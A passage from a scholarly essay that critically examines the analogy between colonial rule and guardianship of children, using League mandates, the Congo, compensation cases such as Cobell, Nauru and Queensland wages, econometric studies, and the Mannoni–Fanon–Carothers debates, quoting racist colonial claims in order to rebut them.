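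A gradualist can reply that a beginner who jumps into deep water may drown. Macaulay's soldiers have time to learn moderation because a night's drunkenness does not use up the wine, but if a parliament fails and the army closes it, the next generation grows up without elections to practise with. Chiu and Taylor describe a less obvious danger. People who have political freedom but are not used to exercising it may fall under the influence of a demagogue, who keeps the popular votes while destroying deliberation and compromise.

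These arguments can be reconciled. A people can start with elected councils that have real but limited powers, as swimmers start in shallow water. Such councils give people some freedom to use, as Kant's argument requires, and keep early mistakes survivable, as the gradualist's requires. Neither argument supports a ruler who withholds every election until his subjects are ready for one. The gradualist also has to show that foreign rule is necessary, since an independent country can build up its own institutions step by step. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

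### Iraq and the other mandates

The League of Nations came closer than any earlier system to certifying a people's maturity from outside, but it set an end to guardianship for only one of its three classes of mandate. A League of Nations account lists Syria and Lebanon, Palestine and Transjordan, and Iraq in class "A", where guardianship would last until the nation could stand alone. The account describes autonomy as impossible for class "B" (the Cameroons, Togoland, Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi). Class "C" comprised South West Africa and the Pacific islands.

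On 4 November 1929 Britain announced that it would recommend Iraq for membership of the League of Nations in 1932. *The Proposed Termination of the Iraq Mandate*, published in an American law journal, remarked how unusual it was for a great power to try to convince sceptical outsiders that its dependency was ready for independence. Until then, dependencies had usually had to fight for it. In the League's minutes of 1929, the chairman of its Permanent Mandates Commission said that Britain wanted "its ward" to "be declared of age".

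Iraq's government had won office promising conscription, and Britain had refused to let foreign troops enforce it. Rappard, a member of the Commission, asked what would happen if the British forces left and Iraqis resisted passively. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) record that in June 1931 the Commission considered the general conditions for ending any mandate. League minutes from that autumn (1931) show that it then examined whether Iraq had a settled government and an administration that could keep essential services running, and whether it could preserve its territory and independence.

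These questions concern institutions and armies, not whether adult Iraqis could reason. They are sensible questions to ask about a new state, but several League members would soon have failed such a test. Within ten years Ethiopia, Czechoslovakia and Poland had lost their territory to invaders, and nobody took these defeats as evidence that their people were like children.

The Commission recommended independence on condition that Iraq accept safeguards for its minorities, as JTA's *Iraq Independence Approved by League of Nations Mandates Commission* reported at the time. Iraq joined the League in October 1932. The following August, Iraqi troops massacred Assyrian Christians in the north. A gradualist could fairly say the doubters had been right to worry. But Britain, as guardian, was partly responsible for the danger the Assyrians faced, because it had recruited many of them as auxiliary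 soldiers, which had made other Iraqis resent them.

Britain had strong reasons to leave. According to the Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, an agreement with nationalist leaders let it keep crucial economic concessions and military rights while escaping further scrutiny by the League. In the model's terms, *r* was high and the League's questions had added to *c*. Outside supervision probably helped end the mandate by making it troublesome to hold. Iraq was the only one of the fourteen mandates to become an independent state while the League still had authority over them.

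The Commission examined Iraq's readiness because Britain had proposed to end its mandate there. Article 22 gave the inhabitants of a mandate no way to apply to be declared of age, so a guardian that preferred to stay never had to let the Commission judge whether they were ready. The other "A" mandates ended between 1943 and 1948. Among the "B" and "C" mandates, the League's ranking had little to do with when a territory became independent. Most of the "B" territories became independent between 1960 and 1962, along with neighbouring colonies that no commission had examined. Western Samoa, a "C" mandate, became independent in January 1962, six months before Rwanda and Burundi, which had together been a "B" mandate. South West Africa, also in class "C", did not become independent until 1990 because South Africa refused to give it up.

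### The thirty-year plan for the Congo

Belgium answered to no such commission for the Congo, and in the mid-1950s it had set no date for leaving. In December 1955 Jef Van Bilsen, who taught at a Belgian institute for colonial studies, published a plan to emancipate Belgian Africa in thirty years. The Dutch word for emancipation in his title, *ontvoogding*, literally means release from guardianship. He thought Belgium had neglected to prepare Africans for responsible posts, and he wanted to use the thirty years to train the doctors, engineers, officers and administrators a state would need.

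Many Belgian officials considered a thirty-year timetable for emancipation recklessly short. A group of educated Congolese in Léopoldville, the capital, welcomed the idea of a timetable in a manifesto of July 1956. A month later ABAKO, an association of the Kongo people, rejected the delay and demanded immediate emancipation.

Van Bilsen had proposed a date that did not depend on the guardian's later opinion of the ward, which premise (4) lacks. But nobody could hold Belgium to that date, and Belgium never adopted the plan. It held the Congo's first municipal elections, in a few cities, in December 1957. Riots broke out in Léopoldville in January 1959, unrest spread, and the Belgian government feared a colonial war like the one France was fighting in Algeria. In January 1960 it invited Congolese leaders to Brussels, where the two sides agreed that the Congo would become independent on 30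 June that year.

The time remaining before Congolese independence had shrunk from thirty years, which officials had thought too short, to about five months. The timetable changed because Belgian rule had become harder to maintain, not because the Congolese had matured by a generation since 1955. Belgium also expected its officers and civil servants to remain in their posts after independence and its companies to keep their mines.

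Within a week of the Congo's independence, soldiers mutinied against their officers, who were all Belgian. Katanga, the richest mining province, seceded with Belgian support. Opponents murdered the first prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, in January 1961. Joseph Mobutu, the head of the army, seized power in 1965 and held it until 1997. This is strong evidence for the gradualist, because the country's first parliament had no time to learn from its mistakes and a dictatorship then kept anyone else from practising self-government.

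It is weaker evidence for Belgian guardianship. The Belgian state had ruled the Congo for fifty-two years, and the Congolese first voted in a national election the month before independence. They had to govern a country without having been allowed to gain experience with smaller responsibilities first. Thirty more years of the same treatment would hardly have helped. Widening elections and promoting Congolese officers over that time might have, but a Belgian government would have had to continue these reforms even as they strengthened the movement to end Belgian rule.

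### Whether longer colonial rule left more democratic states

If tutelage works, countries that had more of it should, other things being equal, govern themselves better afterwards. The economist Ola Olsson tested something close to this in *On the Institutional Legacy of Mercantilist and Imperialist Colonialism* (2007). He dated the beginning and end of Western rule for 143 former colonies and remaining dependencies. For the 96 that had democracy scores for 2002, he put the scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared them with the length of Western rule.

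Across all 96 countries, an extra century of colonial rule was associated with a score about 13 points higher, but the relationship differed greatly between periods. Among colonies founded before 1750, longer rule was associated with slightly lower scores, though the relationship was not statistically significant. Among those founded after 1850, each extra decade was associated with a score 5.4 points higher. The later version, *On the democratic legacy of colonialism* (Olsson, 2009), reports that the positive effect comes mainly from former British colonies and those of the later period. *Democratisation and the British Empire* (Owen, 2019) describes the link between the length of British rule and lasting democracy as statistically established, though the article responds to that finding.

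These colonies gain 5.4 points a decade, but from a very low base. On Olsson's estimates, a colony founded after 1850 and held for a hundred years would score about 59. He describes countries that score around 50 as very weak states that are neither democratic nor autocratic. Extending his line, a colony would need almost 140 years of rule to reach 80, so one that Europeans took in 1851 would not have reached it until about 1989.

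The larger difficulty is working out what caused what. Most colonies founded after 1850 became independent within a few decades of one another, so differences in how long colonial rule lasted partly reflect when Europeans arrived. Europeans also did not choose their colonies at random. Hariri, in *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (2012), studied 111 countries outside Europe and found that places with old states were better able to resist colonization and are less democratic today. An old state may therefore explain why some countries had both short colonial rule and little democracy. Olsson also found that countries with old states tend to be less democratic, but his estimate of 5.4 points does not adjust for this. He left out Iraq, Syria and Jordan because Western powers ruled them under League mandates, so his data omit some of the clearest cases of declared tutelage.

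Length of colonial rule may also be a proxy for something else, such as how long people had been voting. In *British colonialism and democracy*, Lee and Paine (2019) found that former British colonies were considerably more democratic than other countries just after independence, but that the difference had largely disappeared after the Cold War. They attribute the early lead to Britain's more consistent policy of requiring competitive elections before it left. In *Postcolonial Persistence*, a chapter of their later book, Lee and Paine (2024) report that colonies with long experience of elections usually became stable democracies. Few of those that got elections only in the last years of colonial rule were democratic within a decade of independence. In the successful cases, the first elections often included only a tiny part of the population, and later reforms extended the vote to more people.

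Wilkinson and Onorato, in *Colonial Democratic Legacies*, likewise found that experience of elections before independence predicts democracy well, even when those elections fell far short of full democracy. Bjørnskov and Rode (2021), in *Late colonial antecedents of modern democracy*, used a yearbook from the early 1950s to record which institutions each colony had. Representative bodies, which gave colonies practice in self-government, predicted later democracy, but the size of the European population and the presence of higher education did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of colonial rule as a school.

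Punditokraterne's *Democratic colonies and modern democracy* (2022), a post on a Danish blog, gives raw counts showing that 30 of the 39 countries that were democratic before independence are democratic today (77 percent), compared with 7 of the 36 that were not (19 percent). The post adds, however, that the colonial authorities had to stay out of the elections.

These comparisons do not prove that elections under colonial rule caused the later success. Lee and Paine note that a non-white middle class often pushed for the early elections, and such a class might have built a democracy under any arrangement. The studies also do not compare decades of limited self-government under a foreign power with decades of it after independence, so they cannot show that the foreign power was necessary. They do support the gradualist's view that a few years of voting are seldom enough, but they do not support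 postponing elections until a people is mature. In the colonies where rulers postponed elections longest, people had the least chance to show that they were already mature.

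## Whether guardians served their wards or themselves

The third premise of the childhood analogy, that the rulers are fit guardians, requires at least that they look after their wards well while they rule, even if they rule for too long. Colonial powers usually profited from the peoples they ruled, so few would have met the rule that private guardians may not profit from their wards. Their defenders therefore had to argue that this rule is too strict for governments.

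### Lugard's dual mandate

In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, Lugard (1922), an experienced administrator, called Africans "child races" and wrote that the typical African had the virtues and defects of attractive children. But he also wrote that Europeans would never develop Africa "from motives of pure philanthropy". He said they were there for the mutual benefit of their own industrial classes and of Africans, and he thought a good administration could serve both.

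Lugard started from Europe's needs. Britain's population had nearly doubled between 1816 and 1891, and its workers had come to rely on imported food and raw materials. He claimed that millions of tons of oil-nuts were rotting in African forests because the inhabitants did not know their value. If a merchant buys nuts that would otherwise rot, both he and the seller gain. Lugard concluded that the tropics were "the heritage of mankind", and that neither the ruling power nor the inhabitants had a right to keep their products from people who needed them.

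Lugard relied on competition among buyers to keep the exchange fair, because he thought it would give African producers the highest possible price. Under its "open door" policy, Britain admitted merchants of every nation to its African territories on equal terms and left producers free to sell to any of them, while France tried to reserve its colonies' products and markets for itself. Lugard also pointed to the end of the slave raids that had emptied parts of Nigeria, and to native courts there that had freed more than fifty thousand slaves.

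Lugard was right that one side's profit does not prove the other side's loss. Suppose a guardian builds a railway across his ward's land that earns the guardian 20 a year and the ward 30, and neither would have earned anything without it. The ward is better off, but he might have received 40 if somebody had bargained for him. Only the guardian was entitled to do that, and he was the other party to the deal. Courts forbid such deals even though some help the ward, because nobody independent is there to check which ones do.

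Competition between merchants helps with the price of palm oil, but not with taxes, land, export duties and other matters that only the government decides. French critics said that Britain had already broken its own rule by imposing export duties on West African palm kernels. Lugard answered that any such restrictions were temporary war measures, and that restricting a dependency's markets without its consent or benefit would violate the trust. Yet he also asked whether Africans should help pay for the war or for future defence, and whether a trustee might demand this "after consulting the vocal minority and the more intelligent chiefs". A private trustee who charged his ward for part of his own war debts would have to justify the charge in court.

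Lugard did not want anyone to have that judge's role. He accepted that a power holding a League of Nations mandate wrote its own annual reports, which could give only its side. But he thought the League should not hear complaints directly from the inhabitants, because this would weaken the ruler's authority. He relied instead on public opinion in the ruling country.

### Mill's doubts about foreign rulers

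Mill had distrusted public opinion at home sixty years earlier, in the chapter on dependencies in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He thought foreign rulers lacked both knowledge of the people they ruled and a steady interest in them.

Mill wrote that foreign rulers "do not feel with the people". He argued that they have to learn slowly what a native of average ability knows almost by instinct. They depend on local informants and struggle to tell which ones to trust. Most people fear them and approach them only to get something, so they tend to mistake servility for trustworthiness.

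Officials can correct some of their ignorance of a colony by study, but study does not give voters in another country a reason to care. Mill observed that the English sometimes interfered in India, almost always in the wrong place. English settlers, who had friends at home and access to the public, pressed hardest for interference. He considered them the most powerful people in India, and said they regarded even the simplest protection of the inhabitants as an injury to themselves. A government that wanted to protect the inhabitants usually found it easier to give in to the settlers. Even genuine sympathy for Indians often went to the wrong people, such as deposed tyrants or privileged landholders, who could find advocates in Parliament when the poor majority could not.

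Mill drew from this the general principle that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, while responsibility to anyone else is as likely to do harm as good. One people could keep another as a "human cattle farm" for its own profit, but it could not directly govern them for their own good. At most it could appoint some of its best men to do so.

Mill wanted a permanent body of trained officials with as little as possible to gain from misrule. His model was his former employer, the East India Company. By its last decades the Company no longer traded, and its shareholders drew a fixed dividend from Indian revenue, so they could not earn more by taking more from India. This removed one motive for abuse, but the shareholders still profited, like a guardian who pays himself a fixed sum from his ward's income. The officials also still answered to London. Mill admitted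 that no arrangement could make rulers fully share the interests of the ruled, and that he was offering "a choice of imperfections". A defender of colonial guardianship who admits this weakens the comparison with a parent considerably.

Mill and Lugard expected different things of a ruler who handles his subjects' money while answering to somebody else. In the United States, Nauru and Queensland, people who had been under such guardianship eventually sued their guardians over money or land. These cases overrepresent bad guardians, because honest ones seldom get sued, but they also leave out many bad guardians, because most colonized people had no court in which to sue.

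### The accounts of Native American landowners

Starting in 1887, Congress divided tribal land into individual plots, but the federal government kept control of much of it as trustee. The Interior Department leased out plots for grazing, logging and drilling, and promised to pay the income to the owners through Individual Indian Money accounts. In 2009, the Bureau of Indian Affairs said the trust covered about 56 million acres and more than 100,000 leases. That year the government collected about $298 million for more than 384,000 open individual accounts, or roughly $780 per account.

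Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Reservation in Montana, had found irregularities in the government's handling of the money while she was the tribe's treasurer. According to FCNL (2016), a Quaker lobbying group, whistle-blowers also reported that the department or its agents had pilfered or skimmed some of the owners' money and mixed some of it with general government funds. In June 1996 Cobell and other account holders sued to make the government disclose how much it had collected for each owner and where the money had gone. Berger, in *Elouise Cobell*, quotes her complaint that the government had imposed the system on them and that "we can't fire them".

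Nobody could establish what the government owed. The suit alleged that it had mismanaged more than $100 billion in royalties. After a trial in 2008, the judge put the government's liability at about $455 million, but an appeals court threw out that award the following year. When a private trustee fails to keep proper records, courts usually resolve the doubt against the trustee. In this case, the gaps made it harder for the owners to prove any particular sum, and so partly protected the government from liability for its conduct as guardian.

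The two sides settled in December 2009, after seven trials and ten trips to the court of appeals, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior and Justice Department Announce Settlement of Cobell Lawsuit*. Congress authorized the settlement a year later. Cobell died in October 2011, before the first payments went out.

The usual figure for the settlement, $3.4 billion, overstates the compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* explains that $1.4 billion was for members of the class that had sued. Shared equally among the 500,000 owners whom FCNL mentions, this would have come to $2,800 each before legal fees, for a system that had run for more than a century. The other $2 billion was for buying small shares in plots that inheritance had divided among many owners. The owners could choose whether to sell, tribes gained the use of the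 land, and the department expected to save on administration. The programme may well have been sensible, but it did not compensate owners for income they had never received, because the money was payment for land they still owned.

The whistle-blowers' reports suggest some theft, but much of the failure looks like neglect. Mill's argument explains why the neglect could last so long. The department answered to Congress, and the account holders were a small and mostly poor part of the electorate.

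### Nauru's phosphate

Britain, Australia and New Zealand openly profited from Nauru, a small Pacific island rich in phosphate, which farmers use as fertilizer. They shared the right to exploit the island after Germany lost it in the First World War. Lugard thought a mandated territory's revenue should normally stay there, but he allowed rare exceptions if Parliament approved them. He gave as an example Nauru, which by his count had 1,700 inhabitants. He wrote that "no possible injustice" would be done to the people if the balance of the royalties went to the ruling power in such a case.

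He presumably meant that so few people could not need so much money. No court would accept this argument from a private guardian. If a child inherits a gold mine, her guardian may not keep whatever it earns beyond the cost of bringing her up.

The three governments mined the phosphate through a joint commission and supplied it to their own farmers at cost, well below the market price. The Nauruans' guardians therefore owned the mine and were also its main customers. Any increase in the Nauruans' royalty would have raised the price of fertilizer for the guardians' own voters. Lugard had expected parliamentary scrutiny to protect wards in such cases. He noted that members of the British Parliament challenged the arrangement in 1920, but it continued.

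After the Second World War, Nauru became a United Nations trust territory under the same three states, and Australia ran the administration. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so the Nauruans could not sue their trustee there until they became independent. Nauru gained independence in 1968 and sued Australia in May 1989. Its main claim was that Australia had a duty to restore the land mined before July 1967, where the digging had left bare coral pinnacles.

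Australia argued, among other things, that the Nauruans had waived their claims before independence and that Nauru could not sue one of three responsible states alone. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992) summarizes the judgment of June 1992, which rejected nearly all of Australia's objections and allowed the case to proceed. The two governments settled in 1993, twenty-five years after independence and more than seventy after the mandate began, so the court never decided whether Australia had breached its duties as trustee.

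Nauru kept mining after independence, and its governments lost most of the proceeds through bad investments and extravagance. A defender of the trustees could cite these losses, which show that Nauruans needed protection from their own leaders too. But the losses do not justify what the trustees took earlier, because taking people's money is wrong even if they would have wasted it.

### Withheld wages in Queensland

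Under Queensland's "protection" laws, employers paid much of the wages of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander workers to the government, which acted as the workers' guardian and had promised to hold the money for them. The Wire's *Stolen Wages Settled But The Impact Is Everlasting* reports that officials often lost the wages, failed to pay them or handed out much less than the workers had earned. The historian Ros Kidd learned of this in the early 1990s and spent years campaigning for repayment.

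As with the American accounts, nobody knew the total. Peter Beattie, a former premier of Queensland, estimated it at close to A$500 million, according to Junkee's *Queensland Is Finally Paying Back $190 Million In Stolen Wages* (2019). His government had offered only A$55.6 million. The journalist Amy McQuire, whom Junkee quotes, wrote that the state had used the money to help pay for its infrastructure. If so, the guardian had spent its wards' wages on itself, as well as keeping bad accounts.

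In 2016 Hans Pearson, one of the workers, sued on behalf of everyone under these controls between 1939 and 1972. According to the Queensland Government's *Pearson v. State of Queensland*, the parties agreed in July 2019 on A$190 million, including legal costs, and the Federal Court confirmed the arrangements in January 2020. The total was 38 percent of Beattie's estimate. If the class had about 10,000 members, as press reports estimated, each would receive at most A$19,000 on average. The oldest wages were eighty years overdue, and many of the workers had died.

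The Conversation described the settlement as the first recognition that such claims had legal as well as moral merit, but a settlement does not bind courts in later cases. In 2020, a judge called the state's policies "discriminatory, unjust…and disgraceful" (Lawyerly, 2020).

The Queensland case especially weakens the claim that guardians served their wards, because the claim that wards were incompetent gave the state the opportunity to profit from them. The state took charge of workers' wages on the grounds that they could not manage money, even though ranchers trusted such men with herds of cattle. The workers could not collect their own pay, and the state gained the use of it.

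### Whether the ruled became richer

A defender could reply that these cases leave out the wider benefits of colonial rule. The political scientist Bruce Gilley argued in 2017 that Western colonialism generally benefited the people it ruled, and his critics answered that he passed over most of its killing and forced labour. Colonial governments did build schools, ports and roads. But it is hard to tell which later outcomes colonial rule caused, so economists have looked for cases in which something close to chance decided who ruled a place, for how long or how.

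Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, compares the parts of India that British officials governed with those where Indian princes ran internal affairs under British supremacy. The British tended to annex the places they found most useful, so a simple comparison would mislead. To correct for this, Iyer uses a mid-nineteenth-century rule that let Britain annex a princely state if its ruler died without a natural heir. Whether a prince left an heir had little to do with how fertile his land was. After this correction, she finds that the directly ruled areas had significantly fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence.

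In another study of the same division, Kundu and Vats (2021) estimate that investment is 8 to 10 percent lower in the areas that Britain ruled directly.

These results count against the theory of tutelage. Mill thought that British protection made many Indian princes oppressive or feeble, yet their subjects ended up with better public services than the people British officials were supposed to be educating. But the study compares two forms of British power, so it does not show how India would have fared without the British.

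The evidence from islands is more favourable to the colonizers. *Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote 2009) compares income per person in 2000 on 81 islands with the number of years each had been a European colony, allowing for size and distance from the equator. The longer an island had been a colony, the richer it was. The paper uses wind patterns to separate the effect of colonial rule from whatever might have attracted colonizers. Wind made some islands easier for sailing ships to reach, but it should not directly affect incomes now that ships have engines. The relationship held when the analysis relied on the wind alone.

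In an earlier version of the paper, Feyrer and Sacerdote reported that years of colonial rule after 1700 did more for modern income than earlier years. They found no effect from years of rule in the twentieth century, when colonial powers talked most about trusteeship. Islands that were still colonies at the end of that century were richer, but some of them receive large subsidies from the ruling country, which may explain part of the difference.

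Every island in the study became a colony at some point, so the study compares longer colonial rule with shorter rule, not with independence. It also measures the income of whoever lives on an island now. On Hispaniola, Spanish rule destroyed most of the original population within decades, and on many Caribbean islands Europeans brought in enslaved Africans to grow sugar. If the descendants of those Africans are now fairly well off, that does not help the people whom the colonizers first claimed as wards, and it does not show that the colonizers were good guardians to them.

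In Java, the places where the guardian forced people to work for its own profit later did better. From the 1830s, under what became known as the Cultivation System, the Dutch made peasants there grow sugar cane and process it for the colonial government. In *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, Dell and Olken (2017) compared the areas around the Dutch sugar factories with similar places where the Dutch could have built a factory but did not. The areas near the old factories are more industrialized today and have better infrastructure, and the people there are richer and have had more schooling.

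Dell and Olken also compared villages just inside a factory's catchment area, which had to grow cane, with villages just outside it. Neighbouring villages should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference at the boundary probably comes from the sugar system. The villages that had to grow cane own more communal land and have had more schools and substantially higher levels of education, historically and today.

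In MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia*, Olken says that the paper does not argue that Dutch rule was "a net good for the people of the time". Both groups of villages were under Dutch rule, so the comparison shows only that a village in the sugar system later did better than its neighbour outside it. The factories brought roads, railways and a sugar industry, which the Dutch built to get sugar to Europe and which outlasted the forced labour.

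The Javanese results show why later prosperity is poor evidence that a guardian was loyal. Suppose a guardian takes charge of $100,000 for a child, steals half and invests the rest, which triples by the time the child comes of age. The child receives $150,000 and is richer than when he started, but an honest guardian who invested the full sum the same way would have given him $300,000. The theft doesn't show up if we compare his wealth before and after, or if we compare him with a child who had no guardian and inherited nothing. We would need to know what he would have received from a guardian who put his interests first, and none of these studies measures the equivalent for colonial rule.

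A guardian who uses his position for himself is disloyal even if his ward, by luck, loses nothing. A loyal guardian may invest carefully and still lose the money in a crash, so the poverty of a former colony does not prove that its rulers cheated it. To judge a guardian's loyalty, one has to look at what he received, what he spent and whom he was trying to benefit. The plaintiffs in *Cobell* asked their guardian for such an account, and after thirteen years in court they accepted a money settlement instead.

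## How being treated as children affected rulers and ruled

Colonial officials, employers and doctors often described the adults under them as impulsive, lacking in initiative and dependent on whoever was in charge, and used this to justify ruling them. Even where such descriptions were accurate, they did not establish whether people had behaved this way before colonial rule or because of it. For example, if a labourer waited for orders because his overseer beat anyone who acted without them, his waiting was not evidence that he needed an overseer.

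### How grown men became "boys"

Europeans in many colonies, like white people in the American South, called grown black men "boy". Agrawal and Buchanan would count this as one of the humiliations that follow from the nonautonomy assumption. Rudyard Kipling's poem "The White Man's Burden" (1899), which urged the United States to govern the Philippines, described the people there as "Half devil and half child". A ruler who saw his subjects this way could justify both looking after them and using force against them, and could decide for himself which to do.

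Albert Schweitzer, an Alsatian theologian and doctor who opened a hospital in Gabon in 1913, wrote that he told Africans, "I am your brother, it is true, but your elder brother." He spent much of his life caring for African patients and was probably as sincere a guardian as any. But his phrase sets no end to the elder brother's authority, because a younger brother, unlike a child, never outgrows that position.

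The psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, who grew up in Martinique and trained in France, wrote in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) that a white man addressing a black man "behaves exactly like an adult with a child". He said he had watched hundreds of white men do this. A doctor would politely ask twenty European patients to sit down and describe their symptoms. When the next patient was black or Arab, the doctor called him "boy" and questioned him in broken French. If the patient replied in broken French, the doctor concluded that this was simply how such people were.

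The doctor had helped to produce the evidence he relied on. His patient may have been copying him, or humouring a man whose help he needed. Fanon gave no figures and deliberately left out white people who behaved normally, as a physician who finds a healthy liver moves on to the diseased kidneys, so his observations show how the habit worked but not how common it was. Even when he caught himself talking down to a seventy-three-year-old farm woman with dementia, he considered it a failure on his part.

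### Mannoni's two complexes

In March 1947 people in Madagascar, which France had annexed in 1896, rose against French rule, and French forces suppressed the rising with great violence. Octave Mannoni, a Frenchman who had lived on the island for some twenty years, tried to explain the relationship between colonizer and colonized behind the rising in *Psychology of Colonization* (1950), published in English as *Prospero and Caliban*. He argued that each side brought a psychological need to the colony and that the two needs were complementary.

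Mannoni thought that the Malagasy, the people of Madagascar, had a dependency complex long before the French arrived. They venerated their ancestors, fathers interpreted the wishes of the dead, and people felt secure as long as they had a place in this order. Mannoni distinguished this dependence from a feeling of inferiority. He argued that the Malagasy transferred their dependence to the Europeans when they came, and felt inferior only if the new relationship failed. He wrote that "Not all peoples can be colonized", only those who feel a need for dependence. Such peoples, he claimed, had unconsciously expected the Europeans and even wanted them to come. As evidence, he cited legends about strangers who would arrive from the sea with wonderful gifts.

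One of Mannoni's examples was his Malagasy tennis coach, to whom he had given quinine for malaria. The coach had never asked him for anything before, but then began asking for presents, such as tennis shoes. Mannoni concluded that the coach had come to regard him as a protector. That is possible, but the coach may simply have asked for more because he had learned that his wealthy client gave things away.

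Mannoni named the colonizer's need after Prospero, the exiled duke in Shakespeare's *The Tempest* who rules an island and keeps the native Caliban as a slave. He thought the typical colonist could not accept a world in which he had to respect other people, and so went somewhere he could dominate them. He called this urge "infantile in origin", so in his view the ruler, too, had failed to outgrow something.

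If Mannoni was right that the colonist needs to dominate, the third premise of the childhood analogy is hard to defend, because such a man will not want his wards to grow up. Mannoni's account of the Malagasy supports the second premise less than it may seem to, since a person can rely heavily on elders and patrons and still manage his own affairs well. Before the French annexation, Madagascar had a kingdom with ministers, written laws and schools.

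### Fanon's objections and the seven dreams

Fanon largely accepted Mannoni's portrait of the colonist, though he added that many Europeans went to the colonies to get rich quickly. His main objection concerned when the inferiority complex of the colonized began. Mannoni started from the idea that the colonial situation itself creates illusions and misunderstandings, but he also wrote that when a Malagasy adult developed an inferiority complex in a new environment, this proved almost beyond doubt that the germ of it had been present since childhood.

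Fanon compared the claim that colonized peoples were already dependent when their rulers arrived to the way an insurance expert might assess a worker with varicose veins. The expert blames the weak walls of the man's veins and treats his ten hours a day on his feet as a mere complication, so the employer owes him very little. The claim likewise leaves a colonial government with little responsibility for its subjects' dependence.

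Fanon held that "It is the racist who creates his inferior." Mannoni had written that only people who are a minority in their surroundings have an inferiority complex about skin colour. Fanon replied that Martinique's two hundred white people did not feel inferior to its 300,000 people of colour, and that South Africa's white minority did not feel inferior either. These examples show that being outnumbered is not enough to make people feel inferior and that power matters a good deal, but not that racism is the only cause. Fanon also argued that no unconscious wish was needed to explain why the Malagasy had welcomed shipwrecked Europeans, since they might simply have been courteous to strangers.

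Mannoni analyzed seven dreams to explore the Malagasy unconscious. Six came from children and one from an adult, a cook, which is a strange sample for a theory about adults. Most of the dreams are terrifying. A black bull chases the cook up a tree, and an ox gores a girl. Two black men with rifles seize a thirteen-year-old boy. Another boy flees from Senegalese soldiers, and a third hears at school that the Senegalese are coming and finds they have scattered his household. Mannoni interpreted these dreams in terms of the family, the dead and the fear of losing protection.

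Fanon thought readers should interpret the dreams in light of when and where people had them. He wrote that 80,000 people had been killed in Madagascar, one in fifty of the island's population. The number is still disputed, and some historians put it far lower. France had used Senegalese troops there, and Fanon quoted testimony from a trial in the capital that some of them had tortured prisoners. A defendant named Rakotovao said that a French police official ordered Senegalese men to hold his head repeatedly in a bucket of dirty water until he nearly fainted. When he asked for treatment worthy of France, the official told him that he was getting it. The court sentenced Rakotovao to death. Fanon took the rifle in the boy's dream to be "a genuine rifle, model Lebel 1916", rather than a sexual symbol.

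Fanon's explanation is much the better one for the two dreams that name the Senegalese, and probably for the one about the two men with rifles. It is more speculative for the dreams about bulls and for another boy's dream about a shadow that follows him round a garden, because children in peaceful countries also have nightmares about animals and shadows. Fanon did not interview the dreamers. But Mannoni had the heavier burden of proof, since he wanted to draw conclusions about a whole people, and he had passed over an obvious reason for its children to be frightened.

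Neither Mannoni nor Fanon had observed the Malagasy before French rule, so neither could settle whether their dependence was older than the colony. Fanon admitted that he was not trying to be objective, and he drew most of his observations from France and the Antilles. Chassler's *Reading Mannoni's Prospero and Caliban Before Reading Black Skin, White Masks* defends Mannoni's book as a more cogent examination of European colonization than Fanon or most later critics suggest. Mannoni deserves credit for examining the colonizer's mind when most writers looked only at the colonized. But he also made his theory of dependence very hard to refute, because he suggested that French reforms after the war had left many Malagasy feeling abandoned, and that this helped cause the rising. If both obedience and rebellion are taken as signs of dependence, nothing people do could show that they want to govern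 themselves.

### Carothers and the "African mind"

The British doctor J. C. Carothers ran the Mathari Mental Hospital in Nairobi, Kenya, from 1938 to 1950, although he had no background in psychiatry when he started. In 1951 he claimed that the normal African brain worked like the brain of a European after a leucotomy, an operation that cuts connections to the frontal lobes. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, he thought that Africans made very little use of their frontal lobes, and that this "frontal laziness" explained everything from crime to an apparent difficulty in combining complex information.

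Two years later the World Health Organization published a longer study by Carothers, *The African Mind in Health and Disease* (1953). It relied much less on the brain and explained what he called African mentality mainly by upbringing, malnutrition and disease. He described an African mother who carries her baby everywhere, feeds him on demand and "panders to all his whims". His explanation at least allowed for change, as Mill's explanation by bad institutions had. The organization printed a note saying that authors alone were responsible for their views, but its name still gave the book authority.

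Carothers gained much of his experience in places where colonial rule could have produced the behaviour he was trying to explain. His patients were people whom relatives, police or courts had sent to a colonial asylum. Otherwise, a European doctor in Kenya mostly met Africans as servants, labourers and prisoners, who could all get into trouble for showing initiative. Many were also ill, and hunger and chronic infection make people listless anywhere. A notice of *The African Mind in Health and Disease* in an American health journal repeats the book's findings that the average African carried several kinds of parasite and suffered from multiple dietary deficiencies.

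To show that there was a distinctively African mind, Carothers would have needed to compare his subjects with equally hungry and ill Europeans who worked under foreign masters, or with healthy Africans who worked for themselves. Without such a comparison, he could not separate the effects of being African from those of being poor and under orders. If hunger was the cause, his subjects needed food, and that need did not justify colonial rule.

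Reviewers attacked the monograph harshly, but it did not end his career as an expert. *Three psychologies of Mau Mau* (Africa Is a Country, 2021) recounts that the British government commissioned him to write a study of the Mau Mau rebellion, which appeared in 1954. The rebels were mostly Kikuyu, many of whom had lost land to white settlers. By asking a psychiatrist to explain them, the government treated a dispute about land and power as at least partly a mental disorder, much as Mannoni had in Madagascar.

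In the final chapter of *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961), Fanon answered Carothers and the French psychiatrists in Algiers with similar views. He argued that the laziness colonizers complained about was often sabotage, because a man who hates the system he works for has no reason to work hard. This explains the behaviour without a theory of the African brain, and it fits Mill's remark that Irish labourers who seemed idle at home worked hard in America. But workers may also be slow because they are tired, badly paid or bored, and Fanon did not show how many were resisting. To find out, one would have to see how the same people worked on their own farms.

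### What ruling did to the rulers

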